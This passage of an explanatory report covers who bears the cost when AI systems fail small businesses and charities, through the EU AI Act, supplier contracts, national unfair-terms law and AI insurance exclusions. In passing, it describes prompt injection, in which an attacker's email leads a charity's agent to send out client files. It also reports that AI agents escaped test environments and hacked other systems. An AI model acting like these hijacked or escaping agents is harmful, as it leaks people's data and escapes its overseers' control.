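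Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied how this might work for a recruitment system built on another company's model. With developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy into questions for the vendor. They warn that the vendor, though responsible under the Act for the finished system, may not get enough information from the model provider to show that it complies. The deployer may then struggle to supervise the product properly. A large bank can at least press its suppliers for answers, which a six-person vendor usually can't.

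### Fine-tuning and the one-third guideline

An organisation that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as an indication of such a change, so the modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

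Almost no small organisation will come close to the guideline. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). If the original provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the guideline of a third would be 5 trillion. An organisation that fine-tunes the model on 500 emails of 300 tokens each, three times over, uses 450,000 tokens. It would need about 11 million times as much text to reach the guideline.

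When a modification falls below the one-third guideline, Orrick infers that the original provider usually remains responsible for the model's documentation, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Orrick therefore advises model providers to require customers to report their modifications, submit to audits and cover any resulting fines. A small organisation can owe these duties by contract even if its modifications fall far below the guideline.

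The guideline also applies only to the model. A vendor that does no fine-tuning is still the provider of the recruitment system it sells. The Product Liability Directive has no computing threshold, so fine-tuning a model on a few hundred examples could make an organisation a manufacturer if that made the model substantially more dangerous.

### Deployers' duties and the new dates

Article 26 requires deployers of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and make sure any data they supply are relevant. They must monitor how it works, report serious problems and stop using it if it appears dangerous. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. A care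 agency could do most of this, but only if the vendor's instructions are clear and the product gives the agency access to its logs.

These duties don't yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a July amendment, moved the start date for recruitment and similar high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its start date is exempt until someone substantially modifies it, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A care agency could therefore keep using a ranking product from 2026 for some time without these duties, but discrimination law already applies. The delay also affects product liability, because a claimant can't base a presumption of defect on a safety requirement that isn't yet in force.

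Other parts of the Act already apply. A letting agency that builds its own chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The amendment's new relief goes mostly to medium-sized companies. Small firms already had simpler documentation, lighter expectations for quality management, priority access to official test schemes and lower maximum fines. The amendment extends these to firms with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €30,000. Small firms must still meet the main duties. The amendment also widens the circumstances in which organisations may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity,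 to detect bias, which could help the care agency's vendor.

### The Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December. It had not announced any by 5 December. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

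A fine would not compensate a small organisation or its customers. A restriction on sales could leave them without a model, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. But if the Commission published findings about how a provider tested its models, those findings could help an injured person or a small firm seeking recourse to prove that a model was defective.

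## What the contracts shift and to whom

When an organisation pays for harm that a supplier helped to cause, its contract with the supplier usually determines how much it can recover. A liability cap could remove most of the Lyon company's recourse, and most small organisations have accepted a similar cap by clicking a button. These contracts also determine who is responsible for an agent's actions, when the supplier may cut off the service and where the parties must settle a dispute.

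Three sets of standard terms show the usual pattern. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API and other business products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add to a longer services agreement. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), sells access to its own and other companies' models under a customer agreement last changed on 1 June.

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, replacing one from May 2025. *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records the same liability cap, excluded losses and compulsory arbitration in the new version. Other details may have changed, so anything dated May 2025 is worth checking against the current text.

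| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers | Customer must judge whether they suit its use | Customer is solely responsible for using them (May 2025) | Count as the customer's own content |
| Promise about quality | None | Services will largely match their documentation (May 2025) | None |
| Outsiders' claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property; AI output only from listed services |
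| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Its data, and breaches of the usage rules | Its application, its data, the AI's output and breaches of the agreement (May 2025) | Any claim about its use of the services |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees for the service at fault |
| Not subject to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
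| New terms take effect | 30 days after posting | After 30 days' notice if OpenAI thinks the change matters (May 2025) | On posting |

### Answers, actions and quality

Anthropic leaves the customer to decide whether an answer suits the customer's purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A furniture shop could comply by putting a notice under its chatbot, but the notice might not help much if a shopper sued. Air Canada lost such a case even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

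OpenAI's November terms also make customers responsible for supervising its agentic features and for the actions those features take, including purchases. If an agent orders 200 chairs instead of 20, the customer has to sort it out with the seller or the bank. Anthropic and AWS hold customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, though AWS makes an exception for activity caused by its own breach. Because a hijacked agent acts through its owner's account, these clauses leave the customer with the losses from a successful prompt injection, even though the model provider is usually better placed to prevent one.

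A *warranty* is a contractual promise that something is true or will work as described. Anthropic and AWS supply their services "as is", without any warranty that the answers will be accurate. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, which is unusual. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports a similar warranty in 17% of a sample of AI contracts, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally. The data came from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. The percentages are only a rough guide because Mack doesn't give the sample size.

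### Who pays when an outsider sues

An *indemnity* is a promise to pay another party's costs when a third party makes a stated kind of claim. All three suppliers indemnify customers against some intellectual property claims. If a photographer sues a shop because an AI-generated picture in its advertisement copied her work, the supplier may have to defend the shop and pay the judgment. The indemnities don't cover a tenant's claim against a letting agency whose chatbot gave the wrong deposit rules. They also don't cover the sofa refund, the deleted client records or the biased ranking.

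This makes some sense, because the model provider chose the training data and so should answer for copyright in it, whereas a wrong answer about deposits may result from the agency's own instructions. But the indemnity doesn't cover the tenant's claim even when the model alone caused the error.

The copyright protection also has gaps. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer, or anyone using the customer's service, disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant safety feature, filter or citation tool. A small design firm that switches off a filter because it keeps blocking harmless pictures could lose its protection in a copyright dispute. OpenAI also excludes output that the customer has changed or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic has similar exclusions, but they apply only to the extent that the change or combination gave rise to the claim. This difference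 could matter a good deal, since almost every useful service combines a model with something else.

AWS indemnifies output only from the services on its list, which begins with Amazon's own Nova models, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also exclude beta services from indemnity, and they limit what Anthropic will owe for them to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. A small organisation should therefore check whether a new feature is still in beta before relying on it for bookings.

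The indemnities customers give cover more kinds of claim than those they receive. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to its application, whether or not the customer did anything wrong. Suppose a letting agency pays £30 a month to run a chatbot on OpenAI's API, and a tenant who received a wrong answer sues both companies. If OpenAI has to pay £3,000 in damages and £20,000 in legal fees, it can ask the agency for £23,000. If the agency pays the tenant instead, the liability cap lets it recover at most £360 from OpenAI, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the current agreement, which still leaves both parties' indemnities outside the cap.

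AWS's indemnity is broader still, because it covers any third party's claim about the customer's use of the services, including disputes with the customer's own users. It also requires the customer to pay for the time AWS's staff spend answering court orders for documents.

Anthropic asks its customers to cover less. They cover claims related to data that they or their users provided, or to use that broke Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or unlawful conduct caused the claim. The data clause most naturally covers complaints about the material itself, such as a client list that a charity had no right to upload. Anthropic could also argue that a tenant's question is data provided by a user, so a claim about the answer is "related to" it.

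A six-person agency can't rely on a large company not to pursue it for £23,000, even though the company would gain little and might look bad. An insurer or a buyer of the agency will also read the clause as written.

### What the cap leaves

The three contracts exclude some losses before the cap applies. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. AWS excludes lost profits and the value of the customer's content. If an agent deletes a charity's client records, the charity may recover nothing for their value, even if it has paid at least that much in fees. The furniture shop could argue that the refund it paid was a direct loss, but it would still have to prove that the supplier had broken a promise or a legal duty.

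The cap depends on what the customer has paid, not on what it could lose. An organisation that pays £30 a month has a cap of £360 after a year, but if its chatbot fails in the second month, the cap may be only £30. The cap also falls when prices do. If a cheaper model cuts the organisation's bill to £3 a month, its cap will eventually fall to £36, although a wrong promise by the chatbot will cost it as much as before.

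OpenAI's exceptions are somewhat more generous than Anthropic's. They remove the cap if OpenAI was grossly negligent, whereas Anthropic's terms have no express exception for gross negligence and leave any limits to the law. The May 2025 agreement also let customers claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality promises. But the cap still applied to the total, so a small customer that lost £20,000 of business after a leak might have recovered only £360.

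As written, the caps apply equally to both sides. In Mack's sample of AI contracts, 88% capped the vendor's liability but only 38% capped the customer's, so at least half protected only the vendor. An equal cap still favours the supplier, because a customer whose losses never exceed £360 hardly needs a contract claim, and the cap doesn't cover the customer's most expensive obligation, the indemnity.

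### New terms, suspensions and disputes

Providers can change their terms soon after a small organisation agrees to them. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if the law has changed, and AWS's take effect on posting. ConductAtlas has captured 26 versions of AWS's separate service terms. Anthropic offers to email customers when its commercial terms change, which is worth accepting, but these emails won't cover changes in model performance, such as a new model being worse at answering in Welsh.

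Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would email customers if an update materially reduced what a service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to give notice and leave. A charity whose one technical volunteer was on holiday could easily have missed the deadline.

Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, that there is a security risk, that the law forbids the service, or that continuing would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. The organisations that lost access to Fable 5 in June would therefore have had little prospect of compensation from Anthropic. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using, except in an emergency or where the law requires otherwise.

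Most small claims against Anthropic or OpenAI will not be worth bringing. Disputes go to *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Anthropic's British and EU customers must arbitrate in Dublin under Irish law, and a customer in Leeds is unlikely to travel there to recover £360. OpenAI's May 2025 terms were more practical, because they allowed hearings by telephone or video and let customers bring individual claims in small claims courts. But whoever starts the arbitration pays the filing fees, and both companies bar customers from suing as a group. If 1,000 shops with the same lawyer had brought similar claims together, OpenAI's rules would have split them into at least 20 batches.

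### Whether a system card makes a promise

A small organisation that chose a model because of its system card probably has no claim against the provider if the model turns out worse than the card described, though it may expect to have one.

A customer's best argument for breach of warranty is against OpenAI. The May 2025 warranty covered conformity with "Documentation", which included any documentation OpenAI made publicly available. A system card is public and documents the model. If a card stated that a filter checked every API request, but the filter had been off for a month, the customer could reasonably argue that OpenAI had broken its warranty.

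OpenAI could reply that "documentation" means instructions for using the service, not a research report. Most of a system card describes past tests, and a statement that a model resisted 99% of attacks in a test remains true even if the first attack on a customer's agent succeeds. Elsewhere in the agreement, OpenAI expressly declines to promise accuracy. A legal claim about a specific safeguard therefore has some chance of success, but one based on a test score has very little, and the liability cap would normally apply to both.

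Anthropic makes no such warranty. Its terms include an *entire agreement* clause, which lists the documents that make up the contract and replaces all other understandings about the services. The list includes the usage policy and the pricing page but not the system card.

An untrue statement can be a misrepresentation even if it is not part of the contract. An accurate figure can also mislead if it leaves out something important. But the organisation would have to show that it read the statement and relied on it when it signed up, and few small customers read system cards. One that does should save a copy and note which statements influenced its choice. A dental practice that subscribes to a vendor's product has no contract with the model provider, so the vendor's sales pages are more useful to it than any system card.

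### The case for the cap

Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", and the economics partly support this. Suppose a provider's small customers each pay £400 a year, of which £80 is profit. If one customer in 500 suffers a £50,000 loss each year and the provider has to cover it, the average cost is £100 per customer, which is more than the profit. The provider would have to raise its price by about a quarter to keep the same profit.

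If full cover added £100 to the price, a florist would pay it as well as a company that reads doses from prescriptions, because the provider usually can't tell how dangerous each customer's use is. Full cover would also give customers less reason to take care. Mack reports a related argument from vendors, who say they can't easily give firm warranties for systems whose output depends on probability.

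The cap doesn't remove the £100, though. Twenty customers a year are left with losses of £50,000 each, which many of them can't afford, and most small organisations would probably rather pay £100. The argument about unseen uses is also weak when the failure has nothing to do with the use. If a provider accidentally switches off its prompt-injection checks for everyone, the fault is the same whether the customer sells flowers or reads prescriptions. A provider could keep a low cap for wrong answers and accept a higher one for breaking specific promises about safeguards, or sell a higher cap at a higher price. Neither Anthropic's standard terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement offers customers that choice.

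### The vendor in the middle

Software vendors often pass the model provider's rules on to their own customers. Under Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026), for example, models that Hyland supplies through AWS are subject to the terms of both AWS and the model's maker. IPsoft passes on the usage rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and forbids customers to describe the AI's output as approved or vetted by IPsoft.

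Customers of vendors that build on a provider's model take on the provider's restrictions without getting its indemnity, which belongs to the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly denies rights to anyone outside the contract. If a vendor's product infringes someone's copyright, the provider may defend the vendor, but a customer such as a dental practice depends on whether the vendor has promised to defend it.

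Buying through a cloud seller doesn't necessarily add a second company to claim from. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that Anthropic, not AWS, sells the Claude models on Amazon's service, under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for Amazon's platform. A shop whose chatbot stops working may first have to find out which company's system failed.

Anthropic's business terms don't cover its consumer products, so staff who use personal accounts fall under the consumer terms. Those terms make the individual user responsible for what they submit and for actions the model takes. If a volunteer uses a personal account to tidy a charity's database, the charity may have no contract with anyone in the chain.

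### Promising more than the supplier does

A vendor can lose money by promising its customers more compensation than it can recover from its model provider. Suppose a small company sells a chatbot to 40 letting agencies, pays a model provider £400 a month, and promises to cover each agency's losses from wrong answers up to £10,000 a year. If a model update makes the chatbot misstate the deposit rules at every agency, the company could owe £400,000. Its contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, so the company could recover at most £4,800, or £120 per agency, and only if it proved that the provider had done something wrong.

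The vendor should compare its two sets of promises before it signs either.

| Vendor's promise to agencies | Provider's promise to the vendor | How the vendor can close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of service | Can end the contract on 30 days' notice, or suspend at once | Keep a tested second model ready, or reserve a right to end the service |
| Answers that follow tenancy law | No promise of accuracy | Promise regular checks by a person who knows the law |
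| Up to £10,000 per agency for wrong answers | Twelve months' fees in total | Promise less, or hold insurance and reserves for the difference |
| 30 days' notice of every model change | Notice of some changes | Use a fixed model version, or promise to pass on notice promptly |

A furniture shop has the same problem but fewer ways to solve it. It can't tell customers that it will refund only what its chatbot vendor refunds to it, because consumer law in Britain and the EU restricts how far a shop can limit its liability. Instead, it has to limit what the chatbot may promise, for example by having it quote the refund page word for word.

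### What a small customer can ask for

The limited public evidence suggests that larger customers get better terms. OpenAI drew up a separate enterprise agreement for US federal buyers. Its May 2025 terms also protect customers with a signed order form from most later changes, but not those who ordered through an automated page, as a small shop would. A letting agency that asks a large model provider for a higher liability cap is unlikely to get one.

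The agency has a better chance of negotiating with its vendor, which may have only 40 customers and want to keep them all. The easiest request for the vendor to grant is notice before it changes the underlying model, which only takes an email. Two weeks' notice would give the agency time to repeat its tests. The vendor may limit this promise to cases "where we receive such notice ourselves", which is fair if the provider can change the model without warning, but not if the vendor chose to switch.

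The agency can also ask the vendor to report serious incidents, including those at other customers, within a few days. Data protection law in Britain and the EU already requires a vendor that handles personal data for a client to report a breach of that data without undue delay. That duty doesn't cover a chatbot that invents refund policies, so the contract needs to mention such failures separately.

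The agency can also reasonably ask for access to logs, because it may need them as evidence. The contract should let the agency export them when it leaves, since disputes often start after the relationship ends.

A higher cap is the hardest term to get because it costs the vendor real money. The agency could propose setting it at the amount the vendor's insurance would pay. If a vendor has £1 million of insurance but a £1,200 cap, it will usually owe the agency at most £1,200, and the insurer will pay no more than that. Raising the cap could let the agency recover more of its loss from the insurance, though the vendor should first check that its policy covers AI errors and liability accepted by contract. The agency should also check that the vendor could afford to pay up to the higher cap.

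A trade body may be able to negotiate for many small customers at once. Public bodies can also use the EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, which include a shorter version for systems that aren't high-risk. A town council can attach the clauses to a tender, so bidders have to respond to them.

### Downloaded models

Many *open-weight* (downloadable) models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the material without warranty and excludes contributors' liability for damage unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. These models are also free, so even if liability were capped at twelve months' payments instead of excluded, the cap would be zero.

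Some licences go further, such as Meta's for Llama 4, which requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. A housing charity that downloads such a model for confidential case files may therefore owe the developer money after a lawsuit while having no claim against it.

Paying someone to host the model adds a contract but not always much protection. AWS sells access to Alibaba's Qwen models as third-party content, without a warranty. Customers can reasonably expect a hosting company to keep the system running and the data secure, but it probably won't take responsibility for what the model writes. The Apache licence allows a company that redistributes the software to sell a warranty, but only on its own behalf. A charity could buy one from a local IT firm if it found a firm that was willing to offer it and had enough money to honour it.

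In return, a charity that follows the Apache licence's conditions can keep using the same model file even if the developer changes its terms or closes, because the licence is perpetual and its copyright permission is irrevocable. That may be worth more than a £360 claim to an organisation that worries more about suddenly losing the model than about a wrong answer.

### Unfair terms in Britain, Germany and Ireland

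Judges can refuse to enforce some unfair terms between businesses, but how far they can go varies a great deal between countries.

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If a business uses its own standard terms, a cap on other losses has to be reasonable. Judges consider the parties' bargaining power, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere, and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss.

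A customer can defeat a supplier's liability cap in court, as St Albans council did in *St Albans v. ICL* (1996). Faulty software from the computer company ICL overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, although the company had £50 million of insurance. The courts found the cap unreasonable, and the council recovered about £685,000. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a term limiting a software supplier's liability to the price paid. Both companies were experienced and had similar bargaining strength, and Watford used similar terms with its own customers.

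A charity that clicked to accept a vendor's £360 cap looks more like the council than Watford, especially if the vendor is well insured. The vendor can reply that the charity paid very little and could have chosen another product. The charity has a fair argument, but testing it in court would cost a lot.

German law is stricter. Under the German Civil Code, as the courts apply it, a business can't use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even towards another business. If it breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it can limit its liability only to foreseeable and typical damage. A cap of twelve months' fees will often be lower than the amount of that damage. If a clause goes too far, a court normally strikes out the whole clause instead of reducing it to what the law allows, which can leave the supplier with no cap.

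Irish law gives much less protection to a business that buys a service. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise of due skill and care, but a supplier can exclude that promise in a contract with another business without showing that the exclusion is fair. Irish law has no general reasonableness test like the British one. A court can still reject a clause that limits liability for misrepresentation if it is not fair and reasonable, which is one reason to keep a copy of a provider's statements.

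Anthropic and OpenAI apply Irish law to their customers in Britain and the EU. British judges can disregard a choice of foreign law imposed mainly to avoid the 1977 Act. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives British customers a contract with its American company under Irish law. This looks a little odd, but OpenAI uses Irish law for the whole of Europe, so an attempt to avoid one British statute would be hard to prove. EU rules generally let businesses choose the law for a cross-border contract, so a German customer will probably lose the stricter protection of German law too.

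German vendors may therefore owe their customers more than they can recover from the AI provider. Suppose a four-person firm in Leipzig builds a product on Anthropic's API and sells it to German dental practices. Its contract with Anthropic is under Irish law, so the twelve-month cap probably holds. Its contracts with the practices are under German law, so the same cap probably fails there. The firm may owe the practices their full foreseeable losses and recover only a few hundred euros from Anthropic. It should write its own liability clause with a German lawyer instead of copying the provider's.

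In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding a rule to the AI Act under which unfair terms imposed on a small firm or start-up would not bind it. The rule covered contracts for tools, services and components used in high-risk systems, so it could have helped a recruitment vendor but not a furniture shop. Clauses that excluded liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence would have counted as unfair, but a cap on liability for ordinary negligence might well have remained binding.

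The final Act omits the rule and only lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The EU's Data Act has a similar ban on unfair terms that one business imposes on another, but it covers only terms about data. It might help a charity in a dispute over access to its records, but not a shop that wants its supplier to pay for a sofa refund.

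## Which losses insurance pays and why shared models are hard to insure

An organisation that can't pass a loss to its suppliers may be able to pass it to an insurer. The insurer charges a yearly *premium* and promises to pay for certain kinds of loss up to a *limit*. The organisation pays the first part of each claim itself (the *excess* in Britain, the *deductible* in America). Insurers wrote most of their standard policies before chatbots were common, and they have spent much of 2026 deciding which AI losses to cover.

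### Which policy covers which loss

Insurers mostly sort losses by the kind of harm and the kind of claim, not by the technology involved. *General liability* insurance pays when an organisation injures somebody or damages their property. American versions also cover "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or a copied picture in an advertisement. *Professional indemnity* insurance, which Americans call *errors and omissions*, covers a client's financial loss caused by negligent advice or service. A technology version covers companies that sell software. *Cyber* insurance covers losses from data breaches and computer attacks. *Employment practices* insurance covers claims such as discrimination, and *directors' and officers'* insurance covers claims against the people who run the organisation.

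The next table applies these categories to some ordinary AI failures. It draws on two law firms' guides for American policyholders, Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*.

| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deposit rules | Professional indemnity | The insurer may exclude AI errors |
| A chatbot promises a refund the shop doesn't give | Possibly none | The loss is purely financial, and shops seldom have professional cover |
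| A medicines app sets the wrong dose | General liability or technology errors | The policy may exclude generative AI |
| A ranking product disadvantages women | Employment practices | Some policies exclude any use of AI |
| An agent deletes client records by mistake | Cyber, if it covers accidents | Many policies require an attack or a breach |
| A hijacked agent emails client files to a stranger | Cyber | The insurer may argue that nobody broke in |
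| Members accuse trustees of ignoring an AI risk | Directors' and officers' | Some policies exclude any use of AI |

The false refund promise is the hardest loss to match to a policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that an invented answer is not usually a security incident or a data breach, so cyber insurance will not normally pay for it. Professional cover would fit better, but a furniture shop may have none because it doesn't sell advice. The refund may also count as an ordinary debt to a customer, which insurers rarely cover.

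Ropes & Gray discuss thieves who steal a company's AI login. They think a cyber insurer may pay for the break-in but be less willing to pay for what the thieves then do with the model. Prompt injection raises a different problem, because there may be no break-in. The attacker sends an email, and the charity's own agent sends out the files using its own login. The charity can argue that this is still a breach, because personal data reached a stranger. It should check whether its policy requires unauthorised access to its systems or only an unauthorised disclosure.

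Some chatbot claims concern privacy rather than wrong answers. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes a report in which the cyber insurer Coalition found that 5% of website privacy claims involved chatbots. The claimants said, under a 1969 Florida law, that the chatbot's supplier had intercepted their conversations with the business without their consent.

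Coverage can also depend on how the injured person words the claim. Fenwick calls this "classification risk". If a rejected applicant accuses a care agency of discrimination, the claim belongs under employment practices insurance. If the same applicant complains that the agency pasted a confidential CV into a public chatbot, the claim probably belongs under cyber insurance. An agency with only one of these policies may therefore be covered for only one of these claims.

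### Small claims, repeated claims and contract promises

Many AI losses are too small for insurance to pay. If a letting agency's chatbot makes ten mistakes a year that cost £300 each, and the policy has a £500 excess per claim, the insurer pays nothing. But some policies treat losses with the same cause as one claim. If all ten mistakes had the same cause, the agency would have a single claim for £3,000, and the insurer would pay £2,500.

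The same clause can hurt a vendor. Suppose a faulty model update leaves a vendor owing £10,000 to each of 40 letting agencies, and its policy has a limit of £250,000 per claim. Forty separate claims would each be well within the limit. If they count as one claim, the total is £400,000 and the vendor must pay at least £150,000 itself.

Liability policies also commonly exclude liability that a business has only because it accepted it by contract. This could remove cover for the vendor's promise to the 40 agencies, and for the indemnity that an agency gives OpenAI under its terms. Armilla AI's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises vendors to ask their broker in writing whether such an exclusion leaves their promises to customers uninsured. The question is sensible, although Armilla sells AI insurance and could benefit if vendors find a gap in their cover.

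### Policies that don't mention AI

When a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, which lawyers call "silent AI", it may still cover AI losses. If an agency's professional indemnity policy covers negligent letters to tenants, it probably covers one that a chatbot drafted, because the agency still sent it. The law firm Lathrop GPM says insurers' hurry to write AI exclusions suggests that policies without them may cover these losses. Jones Day, another law firm, notes that American courts read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly.

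Ropes & Gray warn that when a policy is silent, an organisation may count on cover that the insurer later disputes, or never claim for a loss that the insurer would have had to pay. A small charity is especially likely to make the second mistake, because claiming takes time and nobody on its staff specialises in insurance.

An organisation can also lose cover by failing to mention its AI. In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to tell its insurer about circumstances that would affect the insurer's decision. If an agency honestly forgets to mention the chatbot that answers its tenants, and the insurer would have charged £800 instead of £600 had it known, the insurer can reduce every payment by a quarter. The agency could avoid this by adding a sentence about the chatbot to its renewal form.

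*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how, about twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies that didn't mention hacking were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. They are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

### The standard exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability policies are based on. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' trade body Big I, describes three optional exclusions that ISO introduced in January 2026.

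| Form | Type of policy | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Completed operations" means work the business has finished, such as a plumber's installation of a boiler. ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or computer code. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a language model probably meets it even if a business uses it only to sort email. An older program that scores applicants with a fixed formula probably doesn't meet it.

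The words "arising out of" could make the exclusions very broad. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. If that estimate or decision contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. Jones Day recommends asking the insurer to remove the phrase, or at least to make an exception for incidental use. A broker who places policies for 500 plumbers may have more success with this request than a plumber with two vans.

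These three exclusion forms change very little for the furniture shop and the letting agency, because general liability never covered a customer's purely financial loss. They matter much more to a clinic, a care company, a builder or the maker of a medicines app, whose AI could contribute to an injury.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies. (Fiduciary insurance protects people who manage pensions and other benefits.) According to Jones Day, the exclusion defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition would include a spam filter. The exclusion also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not just by the policyholder. Lathrop GPM says such exclusions can also remove cover for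 losses from chatbot statements, poor staff training on AI and failure to recognise other people's AI-generated content.

An agency whose professional policy contains this wording could lose cover for the wrong answer about deposits, which the policy would otherwise have paid for. The agency should therefore look beyond the ISO forms, which do not change that policy.

### How many insurers have adopted them

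Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. Rosanes reports the best evidence in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, drawn from forms that insurers filed with state regulators. Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and almost all 4,078 were for types of policy that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy.

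These are counts of filings, not of insurers or policies. One insurer that filed three forms in 49 states could create 147 records, so 16 such insurers would account for nearly all the records in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) may well be right in its headline, but the filings don't confirm it, because an insurer with an approved form can attach it to every policy or to none. The article names some very large insurers that had filed exclusions by April, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

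State commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to a report by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). But Ropes & Gray note that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. Insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use so that they can add it later. A policyholder could therefore lose its cover at the next renewal with little warning.

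Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). In the same article, the lawyer Alana McMullin expected insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy, but thought competition might hold some of them back. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance and would benefit from wide adoption, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately. The filings don't show that this has happened.

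The ISO forms are American, so a British or Irish policy is unlikely to mention CG 40 47. It may contain similar wording under another name, or a lower limit for AI claims, which is easier to miss. According to Ropes & Gray, some insurers also cover an organisation only if it discloses how it uses and supervises AI. An agency that tells its insurer that a person approves every letter should make sure this happens.

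### Insurance that expressly covers AI

*Affirmative cover* is insurance whose wording explicitly includes losses caused by AI. The table compares five examples using their sellers' descriptions, none of which includes a price.

| Cover | Intended buyer | What it pays for | Published limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Small and medium-sized businesses | Injury, property damage, advertising injury | None given | Bought through another insurer's policy |
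| Testudo | Businesses using vendors' AI | Others' losses from negligent AI errors, including financial loss | None given | Claim made while the policy is in force |
| Armilla | AI companies and larger businesses | False answers, agent errors, leaks, some fines | $25 million in total | Certification of the AI system |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Sellers and users of AI | Missed performance targets, some lawsuits | €15 million in one version | Past performance data |
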